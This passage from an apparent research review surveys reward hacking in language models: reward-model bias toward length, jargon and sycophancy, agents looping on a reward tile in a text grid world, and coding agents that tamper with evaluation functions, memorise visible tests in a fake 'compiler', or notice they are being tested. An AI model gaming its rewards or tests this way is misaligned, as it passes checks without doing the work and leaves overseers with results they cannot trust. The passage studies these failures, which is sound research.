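Tripling the KL coefficient cut the average WebGPT answer from 230 tokens to 120 but hardly changed the length on the other two datasets. Singhal and colleagues attribute most of the length bias to the reward models, whose scores correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72.

Some of this bias comes from raters, and some arises when the reward model learns from them. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, separated the two by rewriting responses to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Across all five features, the models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

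Reward models conflicted with human preferences least on lists, at about 15%, so reward models that favour lists mostly match human preferences. The conflict was above 50% for jargon and vagueness. Reward models preferred responses with exaggerated sycophancy about as often as people did, but the general-purpose models that often replace human judges chose them 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that fine-tuning reward models on counterexamples lowered the average conflict only to 32.5%.

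### Reward loops return in text environments

Two failures seen in control tasks do not occur when a model writes a single response. The first is exploiting simulator errors. A physics engine only approximates real mechanics, so a policy can earn reward with movements that no real robot could make, but adding a token to a text involves no such approximation. The second is collecting the same reward repeatedly, as when a boat hits the same target many times. A response normally gets one score, after it has ended. Both differences follow from how the tasks work, so no experiments are needed to establish them, but they no longer hold once a model acts in an environment.

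*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. Çağatan and Zhao gave language models text versions of small grid worlds that researchers had built for control in 2017. One, Boat Race, is a simplified version of CoastRunners. The agent earns an observed reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, while a hidden score measures progress around the track.

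| Model | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no extra training | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, no extra training | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, after GRPO | about 22 | about 0 |

GPT-5-mini ended up stepping on and off a single arrow, even after describing the repetition in its reasoning. The smaller Qwen models scored near the bottom before GRPO training and learned the same loop during it. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps.

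Çağatan and Zhao attribute the loop to a failure to explore, since the trained models never tried a full lap. The reward also seems to be at fault. Laps earned an observed reward of about 24 and the loop about 22, so training would have favored laps only slightly even if the models had tried both. Part of the failure came from the prompts, which did not state the goal. When the researchers told another Qwen model to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22.

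The problem of early endings recurred in a second grid world, where each step subtracted one point and both the goal and the surrounding water ended the episode. Most of the trained models headed for the water, which lost them fewer points than wandering around. Kostrikov and colleagues had described the same incentive in imitation learning. Replacing GRPO with GiGPO, which assigns credit to individual steps, did not help.

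### Coding models that exploit their tests

In coding tasks, the counterpart of a simulator bug is a flaw in the system that checks the work. Unlike the walking robot, which could not rewrite its reward function, a coding agent with access to the right files can also change the tests that determine whether it has succeeded. The evidence here concerns automatic checks, not human preferences.

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 leading models tasks with tools and tempting shortcuts, including tampering with the functions that evaluate the result. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In 72% of the exploits, the model explicitly justified the exploit in its written reasoning. Models with near-zero exploit rates on the standard tasks had higher rates on harder versions.

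An agent can also exploit its tests without modifying them. *SpecBench* (2026) compares results on tests the agent can see with results on hidden tests that combine the same features. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but results on the hidden tests were worse, with larger gaps for smaller models. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a table of memorised test inputs. The programs that misled raters in the study by Wen and colleagues also passed the expected tests but failed others.

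The problem persisted into late 2026. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports that on hard problems, leading models tend to obtain the answer instead of working it out, and that some recognise they are in a test environment as they do so. To make such behaviour easier to measure, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants detectable exploits in 89 realistic coding tasks, so nobody has to judge afterwards whether a model cheated.

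These studies test finished models, so they cannot show which part of training produced the behaviour. Thaman associates reinforcement learning after pretraining with much higher exploit rates, but the effect has proved difficult to produce on purpose. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which used about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, reinforcement learning elicited less cheating than the researchers had expected. They suspect the choice of model was responsible, because in supervised training, cheating generalised from one coding problem to others much more readily in GPT-OSS models than in Qwen 3 models.
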